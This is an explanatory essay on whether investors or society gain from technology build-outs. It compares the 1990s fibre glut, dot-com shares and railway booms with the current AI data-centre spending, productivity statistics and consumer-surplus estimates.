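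During the Depression, American power stations generated only about a seventh less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, and output passed its 1929 level by the middle of the decade. But Middle West Utilities, Samuel Insull's main holding company, went into receivership in April 1932. The Securities and Exchange Commission later counted 53 utility holding companies, with about $1.7 billion of securities outstanding, that went into bankruptcy or receivership between September 1929 and April 1936. Local companies such as Insull's Commonwealth Edison in Chicago kept running.

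The Dow Jones average of utility shares fell by about 89 per cent between 1929 and 1932. Industrial shares fell by just as much, so the crash can't be blamed on the power boom alone. Industrial shares regained their 1929 peak in 1954, but utility shares took about ten years longer. Utilities pay high dividends, so long-term holders did better than these prices suggest.

### Fibre networks, 1996–2002

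In 1996 Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition, and new companies rushed to lay optical fibre between cities, expecting enormous traffic. Executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. In one presentation, they predicted that it would grow at least a million-fold in five years.

Internet traffic had doubled every 100 days for a short time in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was doubling roughly every year. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.5 in a year and about 2,000 in three years, while doubling every year multiplies it by 8 in three years. A company that planned for the faster rate would have built far too much even if it had won every customer it hoped for, and several companies were building along the same routes.

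Each strand of fibre could also carry much more. In the mid-1990s a strand typically carried one beam of light at 2.5 gigabits a second. Engineers then learned to send many colours of light down the same strand, and by about 2001 the best equipment could send 160 colours at 10 gigabits a second each, or 640 times as much in total. Traffic that doubles every year grows 64-fold in six years, so in principle a route that needed ten strands at the start of that period would have needed only one at the end. Older fibre couldn't always take the newest equipment, so the real saving was smaller.

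Four years after the crash, 85 to 95 per cent of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused, or "dark", according to Fortune (2025). This slightly exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs much more than the fibre, so it makes sense to lay spare strands from the start. Money was wasted mainly where several companies dug trenches along the same route. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks in the United States at around $100 billion, and European phone companies spent a similar sum on licences for mobile internet.

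Shares in companies that sold equipment fell too. Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 a share in 2000 to about $1 in 2002. Ciena, which made equipment for sending many colours of light down one strand, fell 98 per cent, and its revenue dropped from $1.6 billion to $300 million. Nortel, a Canadian equipment maker, was worth $230 billion in the summer of 2000 and had lost over 90 per cent of that a year later, according to Prof G Media.

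Equipment makers usually get their money on delivery, but some, including Nortel and Lucent, lent their customers money to buy the equipment. A maker that lends a customer $10 million to buy $10 million of switches reports a sale immediately but has received no cash. If the customer goes bankrupt, the maker loses most of the loan as well as the next order.

### Global Crossing

Gary Winnick founded Global Crossing in 1997 to lay cable under the Atlantic. The company went public the next year, and by building lines and buying other companies it assembled a network of about 100,000 miles that reached 27 countries. Its market value peaked at about $47 billion, although it never had a profitable year. It filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002 with $22.4 billion of assets on its books and $12.4 billion of debt.

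Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and Singapore Technologies Telemedia had offered $750 million for 79 per cent of the company. By August they had cut the offer to $250 million for 61.5 per cent. Hutchison dropped out in 2003, after American officials raised security concerns, and the Singaporean company completed the purchase alone that December. Creditors received the other 38.5 per cent, along with some cash and notes, and the old shareholders got nothing. At that price, the reorganised company's shares were worth about $407 million, less than 1 per cent of what the old shares had been worth at the peak.

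Global Crossing's cables kept working, and in 2011 Level 3, an American network company that had survived the crash, agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion, including $1.1 billion of debt. The Singaporean owners had by then put in more money to cover its continuing losses, so their profit was smaller than the two prices suggest.

WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. Much of the dark fibre eventually came into use. Duke University notes that the networks greatly lowered the cost of internet access, though many never made a profit for their original investors.

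### Internet shares

More than half of the internet companies on the stock market went bankrupt or disappeared, according to Duke University. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and fell to 1,185 on 23 September 2002, a loss of 77 per cent. According to the book *Bubbles and Crashes*, the loss of market value was $4.4 trillion, and the index did not regain its peak, after inflation, until January 2018.

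The $4.4 trillion is over forty times the cost of the new long-distance networks, but most of it was never spent on building anything. If a company has a billion shares and one of them sells for $50, its market value is $50 billion, even if it has only ever raised $2 billion. If the price then falls to $1, the recorded loss is $49 billion. People who bought at $50 lost $49 a share, but the founders may have paid a few cents for theirs.

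Nasdaq investors who bought before the boom earned a poor return, but they were still slightly ahead at the bottom. The index stood at 1,005 in the summer of 1995 and was 18 per cent higher seven years later.

### How typical are these cases?

Historians remember spectacular failures, so a handful of famous cases can't show how often a build-out ends badly. William Gildea assembled a sample of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that about 200 of them had a boom that needed a physical build-out, and that three in four of those booms ended in a bust. Share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of the peak.

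The 58 per cent is the median fall among the booms that ended in a bust. If about 150 of the 200 did, then about 75, or 38 per cent of the total, had a larger fall. The figure doesn't describe the typical technology boom, because it leaves out the quarter that had no bust.

Warren and Gildea don't explain how Gildea chose the technologies, or how far prices had to rise to count as a boom or fall to count as a bust. These choices could greatly affect the results. Technologies with a dramatic crash are more likely to have left a record, which would make busts look too common. Companies that failed early may be missing from the price data, which would make the falls look too small. Many booms also ended in the same few financial crises, so the 200 cases provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would.

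*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* reports a similar proportion from another study, which found bubbles in 37 of 51 technological innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries, or 73 per cent. That is some support, but both lists probably include many of the same famous technologies, and so the same bias.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, started with share prices instead of technologies and found that bubbles are extremely rare. They examined the whole American market and portfolios of shares by industry, and defined a bubble as a large boom followed by a crash that reverses the gains. Booms didn't reliably predict crashes, but big gains and big losses were both more likely after a boom.

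These findings can both be right. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $300 and then falls by 58 per cent, to $126. A count of busts would include it, but someone who bought at $100 is still 26 per cent ahead. British bicycle shares, one of Gildea's busts, lost all their gains. They rose by over 200 per cent in early 1896, but by the end of 1898 they had fallen 76 per cent from their peak, to about three quarters of their starting price. Portfolios of whole industries also include older companies that barely took part in a boom.

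Share prices in the British railway boom of the 1830s collapsed within a few years, so a count of busts would probably record the boom as a failure. But investors who kept their shares earned more than they would have from government bonds. A better dataset would record investors' returns after ten or twenty years as well as how far prices fell in three.

Average returns also matter more than the chance of a crash to an investor who owns many shares. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research finding that industries whose shares have risen sharply are more likely to crash, but that their later returns need not be lower on average. A few very large winners can make up for many losers, though not for an investor who owned only Global Crossing. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 per cent after 1999 and did not recover until 2009, but then rose many times over.

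### Investors who did well

American railway shares have beaten the overall American stock market since 1900, even though railways shrank from 63 per cent of the market's value to about 1 per cent. Technology shares returned 14.1 per cent a year over the last 29 years, against 10.0 per cent for the whole market. At those rates, a dollar grew to about $46 in technology shares and $16 in the whole market. These comparisons come from Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of a yearbook published by the bank UBS.

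The starting dates make returns in both industries look better. By 1900 American railways had been through three busts and many had gone bankrupt, so an investor who bought then avoided those losses. The technology figure starts around the end of 1996, before the steepest part of the dot-com boom. An investor who started in March 2000 would have waited nearly 18 years to break even on the Nasdaq, after adjusting for inflation but excluding dividends.

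Investors who bought the same index at the bottom in September 2002 had more than quadrupled their money after inflation by January 2018, a gain of about 10 per cent a year. Nobody knew at the time that it was the bottom, and many of the companies they could have chosen went on to fail.

Some of the best purchases were of individual companies. DoubleClick, which sold internet advertising, was worth $12 billion in the boom and $800 million after the crash. Private investors then bought it and made a large profit by selling it to Google in 2007 for about $3 billion, a quarter of its peak value.

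Buying after a crash doesn't always work this well. British railway share prices reached their low around 1850 and stayed low for the rest of the decade, even though the network kept growing and people kept using it.

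## Why do the gains so often go to users and latecomers instead of the builders?

Builders pay for a network at the start, but its customers may take a decade or more to arrive. By then a rival may have laid a competing line, or a new method may have made lines far cheaper to lay, so investors can lose money even when they are right about the technology.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a network costs 100 to build and then earns 20 a year for ever, after running costs. To an investor who can earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere, 108 next year is worth the same as 100 today, so the later a payment comes, the less it is worth now. If the earnings start next year, they are worth 20 ÷ 0.08 = 250 today, and the investor gains 150.

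If the same earnings start 15 years later, they are worth 250 ÷ 1.08^15, or about 79. The investor loses 21 even though the network earns exactly what its promoters forecast. The break-even delay is about 12 years. The last column of the table shows what happens if rivals halve the earnings.

| Earnings start | Value today at 20 a year | Value today at 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 250 | 125 |
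| 5 years later | 170 | 85 |
| 12 years later | 99 | 50 |
| 15 years later | 79 | 39 |

With earnings of 10 a year, the investor loses money if the delay is longer than about three years. Delay and competition often occur together, because a route expected to earn 20 a year attracts several builders.

The interest rate also matters a great deal. At 4 per cent, the original network would break even after a delay of about 41 years, so low rates make a network look worth building even when its earnings are very distant.

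A latecomer who buys the network ten years into the 15-year delay has only five years left to wait. The network is then worth 170, or 85 if rivals have halved its earnings. If the builders are short of cash and sell for 40, the buyer profits in either case.

### Identical cables and cheaper ones

Once a cable is in the ground, carrying more traffic costs almost nothing. Suppose two companies have each spent 100 on identical cables along the same route, and each cable costs 1 a year to run. To earn 8 per cent on its investment, each company needs 9 a year. If a customer offers one of them 5, that company is 4 better off accepting than refusing, so it accepts. The other company then offers a price of 4. The price can fall almost to 1, and neither company would have built its cable for that.

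Noam argues in *The Fundamental Volatility of the Digital Economy* that this problem affects the whole information industry, where most products are expensive to create and cheap to copy. From 1996 to 2001, American capital spending on networks grew by 29 per cent a year while the cost of extra bandwidth fell by about 54 per cent a year. At that rate, the cost would fall to about 2 per cent of its starting level in five years. Share analysts made the problem worse by judging telecoms companies on how much fibre they owned, which gave managers a reason to lay more.

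Each builder's decision could look sensible by itself. The economist Hal Varian noted in *Telecom Crisis*, a set of slides for the American telecoms regulator, that installing 266 strands of fibre cost no more than installing 24.

Technical progress lowers prices even without a price war. If a newcomer can match the first company's cable for 20 instead of 100, it needs to earn only 2.6 a year to cover a return of 1.6 on its money and running costs of 1. The older company must match that price or lose its customers, whatever it originally spent. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, fibre miles on American long-distance routes grew about fivefold and the amount each strand could carry grew about a hundredfold, while demand grew about fourfold.

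### Debt that falls due too early

Debt can ruin the builders of a network that was worth building. Suppose earnings of 20 a year start eight years later than hoped. The network is still worth 135 when construction starts, more than its cost of 100. But the company borrowed 60 of the 100 at 8 per cent, to be repaid with interest after five years, when it owes 88 and has earned nothing.

The network is worth 198 at that point, because the earnings are now only three years late. If lenders are calm, they will extend the loan. If they have just watched other telecoms companies collapse, they may refuse, and a buyer with cash can buy the network for about what the company owes. The shareholders then lose everything, even though the project was sound, and the buyer gets most of its value.

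American telecoms companies borrowed more than $320 billion between 1999 and 2001, according to Noam, and much of the industry's investment depended on debt. Lenders gave more credit to companies that built more, so companies could borrow most easily when they were adding to the glut.

One bankruptcy can also lead to others, because a company that has shed its debts can charge less than a rival that still pays interest. Varian called this "competitive bankruptcy" and said it was endemic among American railways around 1890. In his summary, shareholders and bondholders lose in a bankruptcy and the "public gets cheap telecom".

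Buyers of bankrupt networks took a risk, because few people could see where the customers would come from. Varian thought home broadband would not rescue the industry, because he expected demand at the prices of the time to level off at about 15 per cent of households. By 2010 about two thirds of American households had broadband. Connections had become faster and more useful by then, so the forecast was not exactly wrong, but anyone who had relied on it would have sold too cheaply.

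### Firms that build on the network

The internet's open design let outsiders invent things without asking the network's owners, but it also left the owners with no claim on what those inventions earned. A cable company is paid for capacity, so it earns the same for carrying search results that lead someone to book a holiday as for carrying a page that nobody reads. Search companies do pay for their connections, but the glut of capacity pushed down the price.

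The search company can keep more of its profit because its product is harder to duplicate. Customers hardly notice whose cable carries their data, but many online services become more useful as more people join them. Noam argues that this advantage, together with the low cost of serving an extra user, leads to a few dominant firms such as Google and Facebook. Most firms that tried to build on the network failed.

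Even dominant firms may have to spend heavily just to protect their existing profits. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, reprints and supports the writer Dan Davies's argument about Google's plans for AI search. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and expects that to fall to 90 if it invests or 50 if it doesn't. Investing is worthwhile if it costs less than 40 a year. Users then get a better product, but the firm makes less profit than before.

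### Nordhaus's 2 per cent

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations in the postwar period, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of making something. The innovator keeps part of the saving as profit above the normal return on capital until competitors catch up. From data on profits and productivity, Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the saving at first, and he judged that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year.

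Suppose an innovation saves the economy 100 a year for ever. The innovator earns 7 of that in the first year, and its profits then fall by 20 per cent a year. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, those profits are worth 25 today and the whole saving is worth 1,250, so the innovator's share is 2 per cent. If its profits stayed at 7 a year, its share would be 7 per cent.

Nordhaus also calculated what would have justified the rise in technology shares during the dot-com boom. He assumed that the "new economy" made up 5 per cent of output and that its productivity growth jumped from 5 to 15 per cent a year after 1995. Even then, its firms' value would have risen by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise from 1995 to 2000, only if they had kept 90 per cent of the gains. That is about forty times the share that innovators had usually kept.

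The 2.2 per cent includes only profit above the normal return, so it does not mean that investors lose money. If the normal return is 8 per cent, a power company whose shareholders earn a steady 8 per cent has captured nothing by this measure.

Nordhaus measures the gains using total factor productivity, which includes improvements that no firm could have owned, such as better warehouse practices that everyone copies. This makes the innovators' share look too small. But productivity figures leave out most of what people gain from free services, and counting those gains would make the share smaller.

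The figure is also an average over successes and failures, so it doesn't show how much a particular company keeps. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses it to defend high profits, arguing that a successful product has to pay for the ones that failed. Only 13.8 per cent of drugs that enter clinical trials win American approval. Profits across the economy already have the cost of failures taken out, so successful innovators probably keep more than 2.2 per cent.

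### Did investors have to be foolish?

Mania and fraud are the most familiar explanation for technology booms, and the telecoms boom provides plenty of evidence for both, including WorldCom's false accounts. But a rise and fall in share prices does not by itself prove that investors were foolish.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which the same pattern arises even though investors are fully rational. Fox (2025), in *This Is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out*, considers it one of the most successful attempts at a better explanation than "investors went crazy". In the model, nobody knows how much a new technology will raise productivity, so the economy tries it on a small scale first and adopts it widely only if the results are good enough.

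The explanation depends on how risk changes as the technology spreads. While only a few firms use it, its failure would barely affect investors who own many other shares, so they ask for little extra return. Once the whole economy is about to depend on it, a disappointment would hurt every company at once. Investors can't spread that risk, so they demand a higher return, and share prices have to be lower to provide it.

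In a simplified example, investors expect a firm to earn 5 a year and want a return of 5 per cent, so its shares are worth 100. Good news raises expected earnings to 8, and the shares rise to 160. Then wide adoption becomes almost certain and investors want a return of 10 per cent, so the shares halve to 80 even though expected earnings are still 8.

Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model don't expect the fall in stock prices, because most new technologies stay small and never go through a boom and bust. Historians study the technologies that spread, so they see this pattern repeatedly. Across 50,000 simulations, investors earned on average what they had expected.

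The model predicts that technology shares become more sensitive to the rest of the market as adoption approaches. Economists measure this with beta, the percentage by which a share tends to move when the market moves by 1 per cent. The beta of the Nasdaq index rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002, and that of American railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares lost 58 per cent of their value and other shares lost 34 per cent, which fits the model's prediction that the rest of the market also falls, but by less.

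The railway evidence is thin. Pástor and Veronesi had prices for only 25 railways in mid-1850, the estimates of beta have wide margins of error, and a banking panic struck in 1857. They also cited the jump in American productivity growth after 2002 as a sign that the internet had just been widely adopted, but growth slumped soon after their data ended. They acknowledged a bigger gap, which is that investors in their model put only a negligible amount of money into the new technology until it is adopted. The model therefore can't explain why companies laid so much fibre that nobody used.

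*Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2004) explains how overbuilding can be rational. In its model, companies know from the start that most new markets are small and a few are enormous, but they can discover the size of a particular market only by adding capacity until it exceeds demand.

Suppose half of all markets have room for more than one network, a third for more than two, a quarter for more than three, and so on. A second network then has a one in two chance of finding customers. If ten networks have already filled up, the market is probably very large, and an eleventh has a ten in eleven chance. Companies grow more confident with each success and share prices rise, until someone builds one network too many, the limit becomes clear, and prices collapse.

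Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted the model to American telecoms and concluded that capacity had grown too slowly. Each company that builds shows its competitors how big the market is but earns nothing for that information, so companies build less than would be best for all of them. However, the model fits worst in the late 1990s, the period that matters most, when capacity and share prices grew faster than it predicts. It also assumes that companies know the true history of demand, whereas many telecoms companies believed a false figure for traffic growth.

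The economist Carlota Perez thinks such booms are a regular stage in the spread of new technology. In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (2009), she lists five technological revolutions since 1771, from canals and mechanised factories to computers. Each has an "installation" period of two or three decades, when financiers back many competing companies and the networks they need. This ends in a crash. Governments then rebuild the rules, especially for finance, and a calmer "deployment" period spreads the benefits.

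In Perez's account, investors overreach because they confuse technical certainty with commercial certainty. By the time of the boom, engineers know what they can build. Canal builders could be confident of joining any two rivers, but that didn't mean enough boats would pay to use the canal. Perez distinguishes such booms, in which money concentrates on the new industry, from those driven by cheap credit, such as the one of 2004–07. At the peak of the dot-com boom, technology shares made up as much as 35 per cent of the value of the American stock market.

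Perez's scheme describes railways and the internet well but is hard to test. If a recovery can come decades after the crash that is supposed to lead to it, few events could contradict the theory. The post-war golden age began about 16 years after the crash of 1929. For the present revolution, Perez originally treated the dot-com crash as the turning point and later added the crash of 2007–08. The technology newsletter Stratechery quotes her saying in 2019 that there had been two frenzies and still no golden age. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) describes AI as part of the same revolution, which is still spreading.

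### What would tell the explanations apart?

Share prices can't easily settle the question, so other evidence is more useful. As Wang and Chen explain, a price is too high only compared with an estimate of what the share is worth, and that estimate may be wrong.

- Changes in risk can support Pástor and Veronesi. They argue that theories of mania usually give no reason for beta to rise, and it did rise in both of their cases.
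- Average returns across many booms can reveal repeated over-optimism. If investors always pay too much, then buying into every boom should earn less than the market. Research on industries whose shares have soared finds more crashes but not clearly lower average returns, which counts against a simple story of mania.
- Information that was available at the time can separate bad luck from carelessness. By 1998, published estimates already showed internet traffic roughly doubling each year, so investors who believed it was doubling every 100 days could have checked.
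- Perez's theory needs dates set in advance. Someone would have to say when deployment will begin and which figures should then improve.

On this evidence, changing risk may explain much of the fall in share prices, but it can't explain the duplicate trenches. Companies dug those more because of false forecasts, easy borrowing and the rush to build before competitors did.

### When investors lose and society gains

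Some economists and investors defend bubbles for leaving useful networks behind. Suppose users of the network in the earlier example get benefits worth 30 a year more than they pay, starting when the earnings start. Even with the 15-year delay, those benefits are worth 118 today. Investors lose 21, so society gains 97 overall.

Falls in share prices are mostly transfers between people, not losses to society, because whoever sold at the higher price has the buyer's money. Society gives up the other things it could have made with the labour, materials and equipment used in the build-out.

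But society could have waited. If nobody needs the network for 15 years, building it then costs the equivalent of 32 today instead of 100, and users lose nothing. Society would gain 165 instead of 97, and more if construction had become cheaper. The bubble is worth having only if building the network early leads people to use it sooner, for example because cheap capacity encourages them to invent services that need it. This probably happened with the internet, but nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner those services arrived.

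Duplicate networks are harder to justify. A second identical cable costs another 100 and mostly lowers the price of using the first. Lower prices move money from owners to users, and society gains only from the extra use they encourage. How long the equipment lasts also matters. Railway embankments and cable trenches stay useful for many decades, but an expensive switch may be obsolete before the customers arrive.

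A crash also harms people who never bought a share. After 2000, telecoms companies and equipment makers cut many jobs, and the equipment makers also cut research. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, is hopeful about what follows a crash, but argues that the installation period widens the gap between rich and poor and that governments have to act to reverse it.

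## Is the AI build-out following the same path?

So far the AI build-out resembles the earlier ones in that companies have spent heavily before any clear gain in national productivity. But people have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electric power, and much of the equipment wears out sooner than railway track or optical fibre.

The present boom began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. Economists call such systems generative AI because they produce text, images or computer code. Carollo and colleagues think AI already has all three marks of a general purpose technology, and expect it to have a large and lasting effect on productivity. Late 2026 is still early by the standard of electricity, since electric motors supplied almost none of the power in American factories four years after New York's first power station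 opened.

### Many users, few hours

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the answers by the consultancy Kent Applied. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted the same survey by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and found that the share was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees. Older figures are much lower but aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services.

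*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found much higher adoption. The researchers surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69 per cent said their firms used AI. Recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because researchers ask different questions.

These executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week. About 3,000 American employees who answered the same questions averaged 1.8 hours, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI supports between 1 and 7 per cent of working hours. Electric motors were at about this stage in 1899, when they provided 5 per cent of the power in American factories.

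Suppose people get 30 per cent more done in the hours when they use AI. If those hours are 7 per cent of the total, national productivity rises by 2.1 per cent, or about half a percentage point a year over four years. If they are 1 per cent of the total, the gain is less than a tenth of a point a year. Even an excellent tool would therefore probably have only a small effect on the national figures at this stage.

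Counting hours of use may soon become misleading, however, because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can do a day's work after a few minutes of instruction. A programmer who spends ten minutes briefing an agent would report ten minutes of use. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

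### What executives report

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89 per cent of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. (An earlier version of the paper said over 80 per cent.) More than 90 per cent saw no effect on employment. The average gain in productivity, including the firms that saw none, was 0.29 per cent over the three years.

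The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and the Americans among them expected about 2.3 per cent. The executives as a whole also expected to employ 0.7 per cent fewer people, whereas American employees expected AI to create jobs at their firms.

An American survey gave a much more positive picture. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 corporate executives about AI's effects. On average, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0 per cent in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*.

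The American answers look too high to hold for the whole economy. American productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since 1947, so a gain of 1.8 per cent from AI would leave only 0.4 points of an average year's growth for every other source. The average firm in the survey had revenue of $3.5 billion and planned to spend $8.3 million on AI in 2026. A gain of 1.8 per cent would be worth roughly $60 million to that firm, over seven times the planned spending. AI may return that much for a few firms, but if it did for most, they would probably be buying far more of it.

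Gains seem to vary a lot between firms. Wang and Chen cite a study by the consultancy PwC that found the returns went mostly to firms with strong complementary capabilities. Three years is a short wait compared with the eight or so that Peng estimates industries needed to benefit from computers. The executives in the four countries answered by January 2026, before the latest agents were available.

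### What the official figures show

American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Figures for single quarters are unreliable, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6 per cent. Productivity rose 2.4 per cent over the full year.

| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year |
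|---|---|
| Long-run average since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth has risen by 0.8 percentage points from the weak 2010s, to about its long-run average. Carollo and colleagues conclude that factors predating generative AI explain most of this pickup. Federal Reserve researchers attribute much of it to more investment and to firms using their equipment and workers more intensively, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). If AI has contributed only what the executives in the four countries reported, about 0.1 percentage points a year, it explains around an eighth of the pickup.

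The build-out also affects GDP directly, whether or not anyone benefits from AI yet, because a new data centre counts as investment. But many of the chips come from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $80 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, GDP rises by only $20 million. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimated the net contribution for each quarter and found that it varied a great deal. When imports jumped, they offset much of the investment.

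If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that can use it most. Soto and colleagues sorted industries by exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which contains information, finance and professional services, than in less exposed industries such as construction and transport. But the gap was about the same before generative AI, so Soto and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of an AI effect. A gap that had widened since then would be better evidence.

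The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) points to one place where the gap may be widening. Output per hour in the information sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it did before, and much faster than the national average. The sector includes software publishers, and Carollo and colleagues note that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Part of the gain may therefore come from making AI rather than using it. Gordon disagreed with Oliner and Sichel about how much of the gain from computers came from making them and how much from using them.

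Some economists already see a wider effect. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas at first wrote that the gains in experiments had not reached the national statistics. After a large upward revision to the data in March 2026, Imas concluded that they had begun to. Imas could be right, since the revisions of the 1990s were also upward. But the faster growth since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT existed, which makes it harder to attribute to AI.

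### What users would want to be paid

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $116 billion a year as of July 2025 and $183 billion a year as of July 2026. Official productivity figures miss most of this because three quarters of the users in the March 2026 survey paid nothing.

The researchers asked between 1,500 and 2,000 people in each of three online surveys whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month in return for a sum of money. As in the Facebook experiments, each person received one offer, here of between $1 and $500, and the researchers worked out the average value from the share who refused. The yearly total for March 2026 is

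$124.50 a month × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion

The result depends heavily on the 12 per cent of respondents who refused even $500. The method treats each of them as if they wanted exactly $500, so they contribute 0.12 × 500, or $60, of the $124.50. The total would be about $255 billion if these people wanted $1,000, and about $106 billion if they hadn't thought about the question and would have accepted $100 in practice. Nobody received any money or had to give anything up, so the surveys can't show which total is closer to the truth.

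Nearly half of the users in the March survey used AI for work. Some of what they would lose without it is pay or output, which GDP already includes. A student who gives up AI while every classmate keeps it may also ask for money to make up for the disadvantage, as TikTok users did. Both effects make the surplus look larger than the gain to society. The estimate could also be too low in other ways, because people may overlook the AI built into search engines and customer service, and would probably want more than twelve times the monthly amount to give up AI for a year.

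At $124.50 a month, AI would be worth about $1,500 a year to the average user. Economists have estimated that the whole internet is worth a few thousand dollars a year. AI's value would be a large part of that, which suggests that the $124.50 average is somewhat high.

The trend is more informative than the level, because similar errors probably affect every survey. Between July 2025 and March 2026 the surplus grew mainly because each user valued the tools more. Between March and July 2026 the value per user fell slightly, and the total rose only because there were more users. Late adopters may have less use for AI than early ones. Even at face value, the year's increase of $67 billion would add only about 0.2 percentage points to American GDP growth. Nakamura and colleagues' method of counting free content gave a similar figure.

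Vendors receive far less than this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025, which is under a tenth of the American surplus alone. The estimate leaves out sales to businesses, so it understates what AI companies earn.

### What the builders need to earn

The investors' problem depends largely on how long the equipment lasts. The table gives a made-up example in which investors want a return of 8 per cent a year and need to recover the cost of an asset over its life. It shows how much each $100 invested has to earn every year, before deducting the cost of electricity and staff.

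| Asset | Assumed life | Needed each year per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 3 years | $39 |
| Chips and servers | 5 years | $25 |
| Data centre building and power supply | 25 years | $9 |
| Railway embankment or cable trench | 50 years | $8 |

Soto and colleagues note that equipment accounts for most of a data centre's value. If $60 of every $100 goes on chips and servers that last five years and $40 on a building that lasts 25, the data centre has to earn about $19 a year for each $100 invested. The same $100 spent on an embankment or a trench has to earn less than half as much.

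A short life also makes delay more expensive. When fibre customers arrived years late, the cable still worked, and its owner by then could sell the capacity. If AI customers arrive five years late, $60 of the $100 will be gone, and the owner will have a building and a power connection but will need to buy new chips. An AI crash would therefore leave less for latecomers than the telecoms crash did, although the excess capacity would also disappear sooner.

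AI companies' borrowing is already comparable with telecoms companies' borrowing during the fibre boom. The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). American telecoms companies borrowed a little more than that in the three years from 1999 to 2001, when the economy was about a third of its present size in dollars. In both cases, yearly borrowing is roughly 1 per cent of American GDP. If the cloud companies spent all $300 billion on data centres like the one in the example, those centres would have to earn about $56 billion a year.

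Britain's railway boom was much bigger relative to the economy. Britain spent about 8 per cent of its GDP on railways in 1847. The same share of US GDP today would be roughly $2.5 trillion, over eight times the planned bond issue.

The bond figure understates what the builders owe because cloud companies increasingly lease data centres, and a long lease commits them to payments much as a loan does. But companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, which Global Crossing never had. Those profits let them wait for customers without going bankrupt, although their shareholders still bear any losses.

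Demand is the biggest difference from the fibre boom. Most of the fibre laid in the 1990s went unused for years, while Carollo and colleagues say that demand for data centre equipment exceeds production capacity. However, AI companies use much of their computing power to train new models and run experiments, and they pay for part of it with investors' money. That demand would shrink if investors stopped funding them, as Nortel's sales shrank when its customers could no longer borrow.

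AI companies may also find it hard to charge more than their rivals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one. If users see the tools as interchangeable, companies will have to compete on price, like the owners of identical cables.

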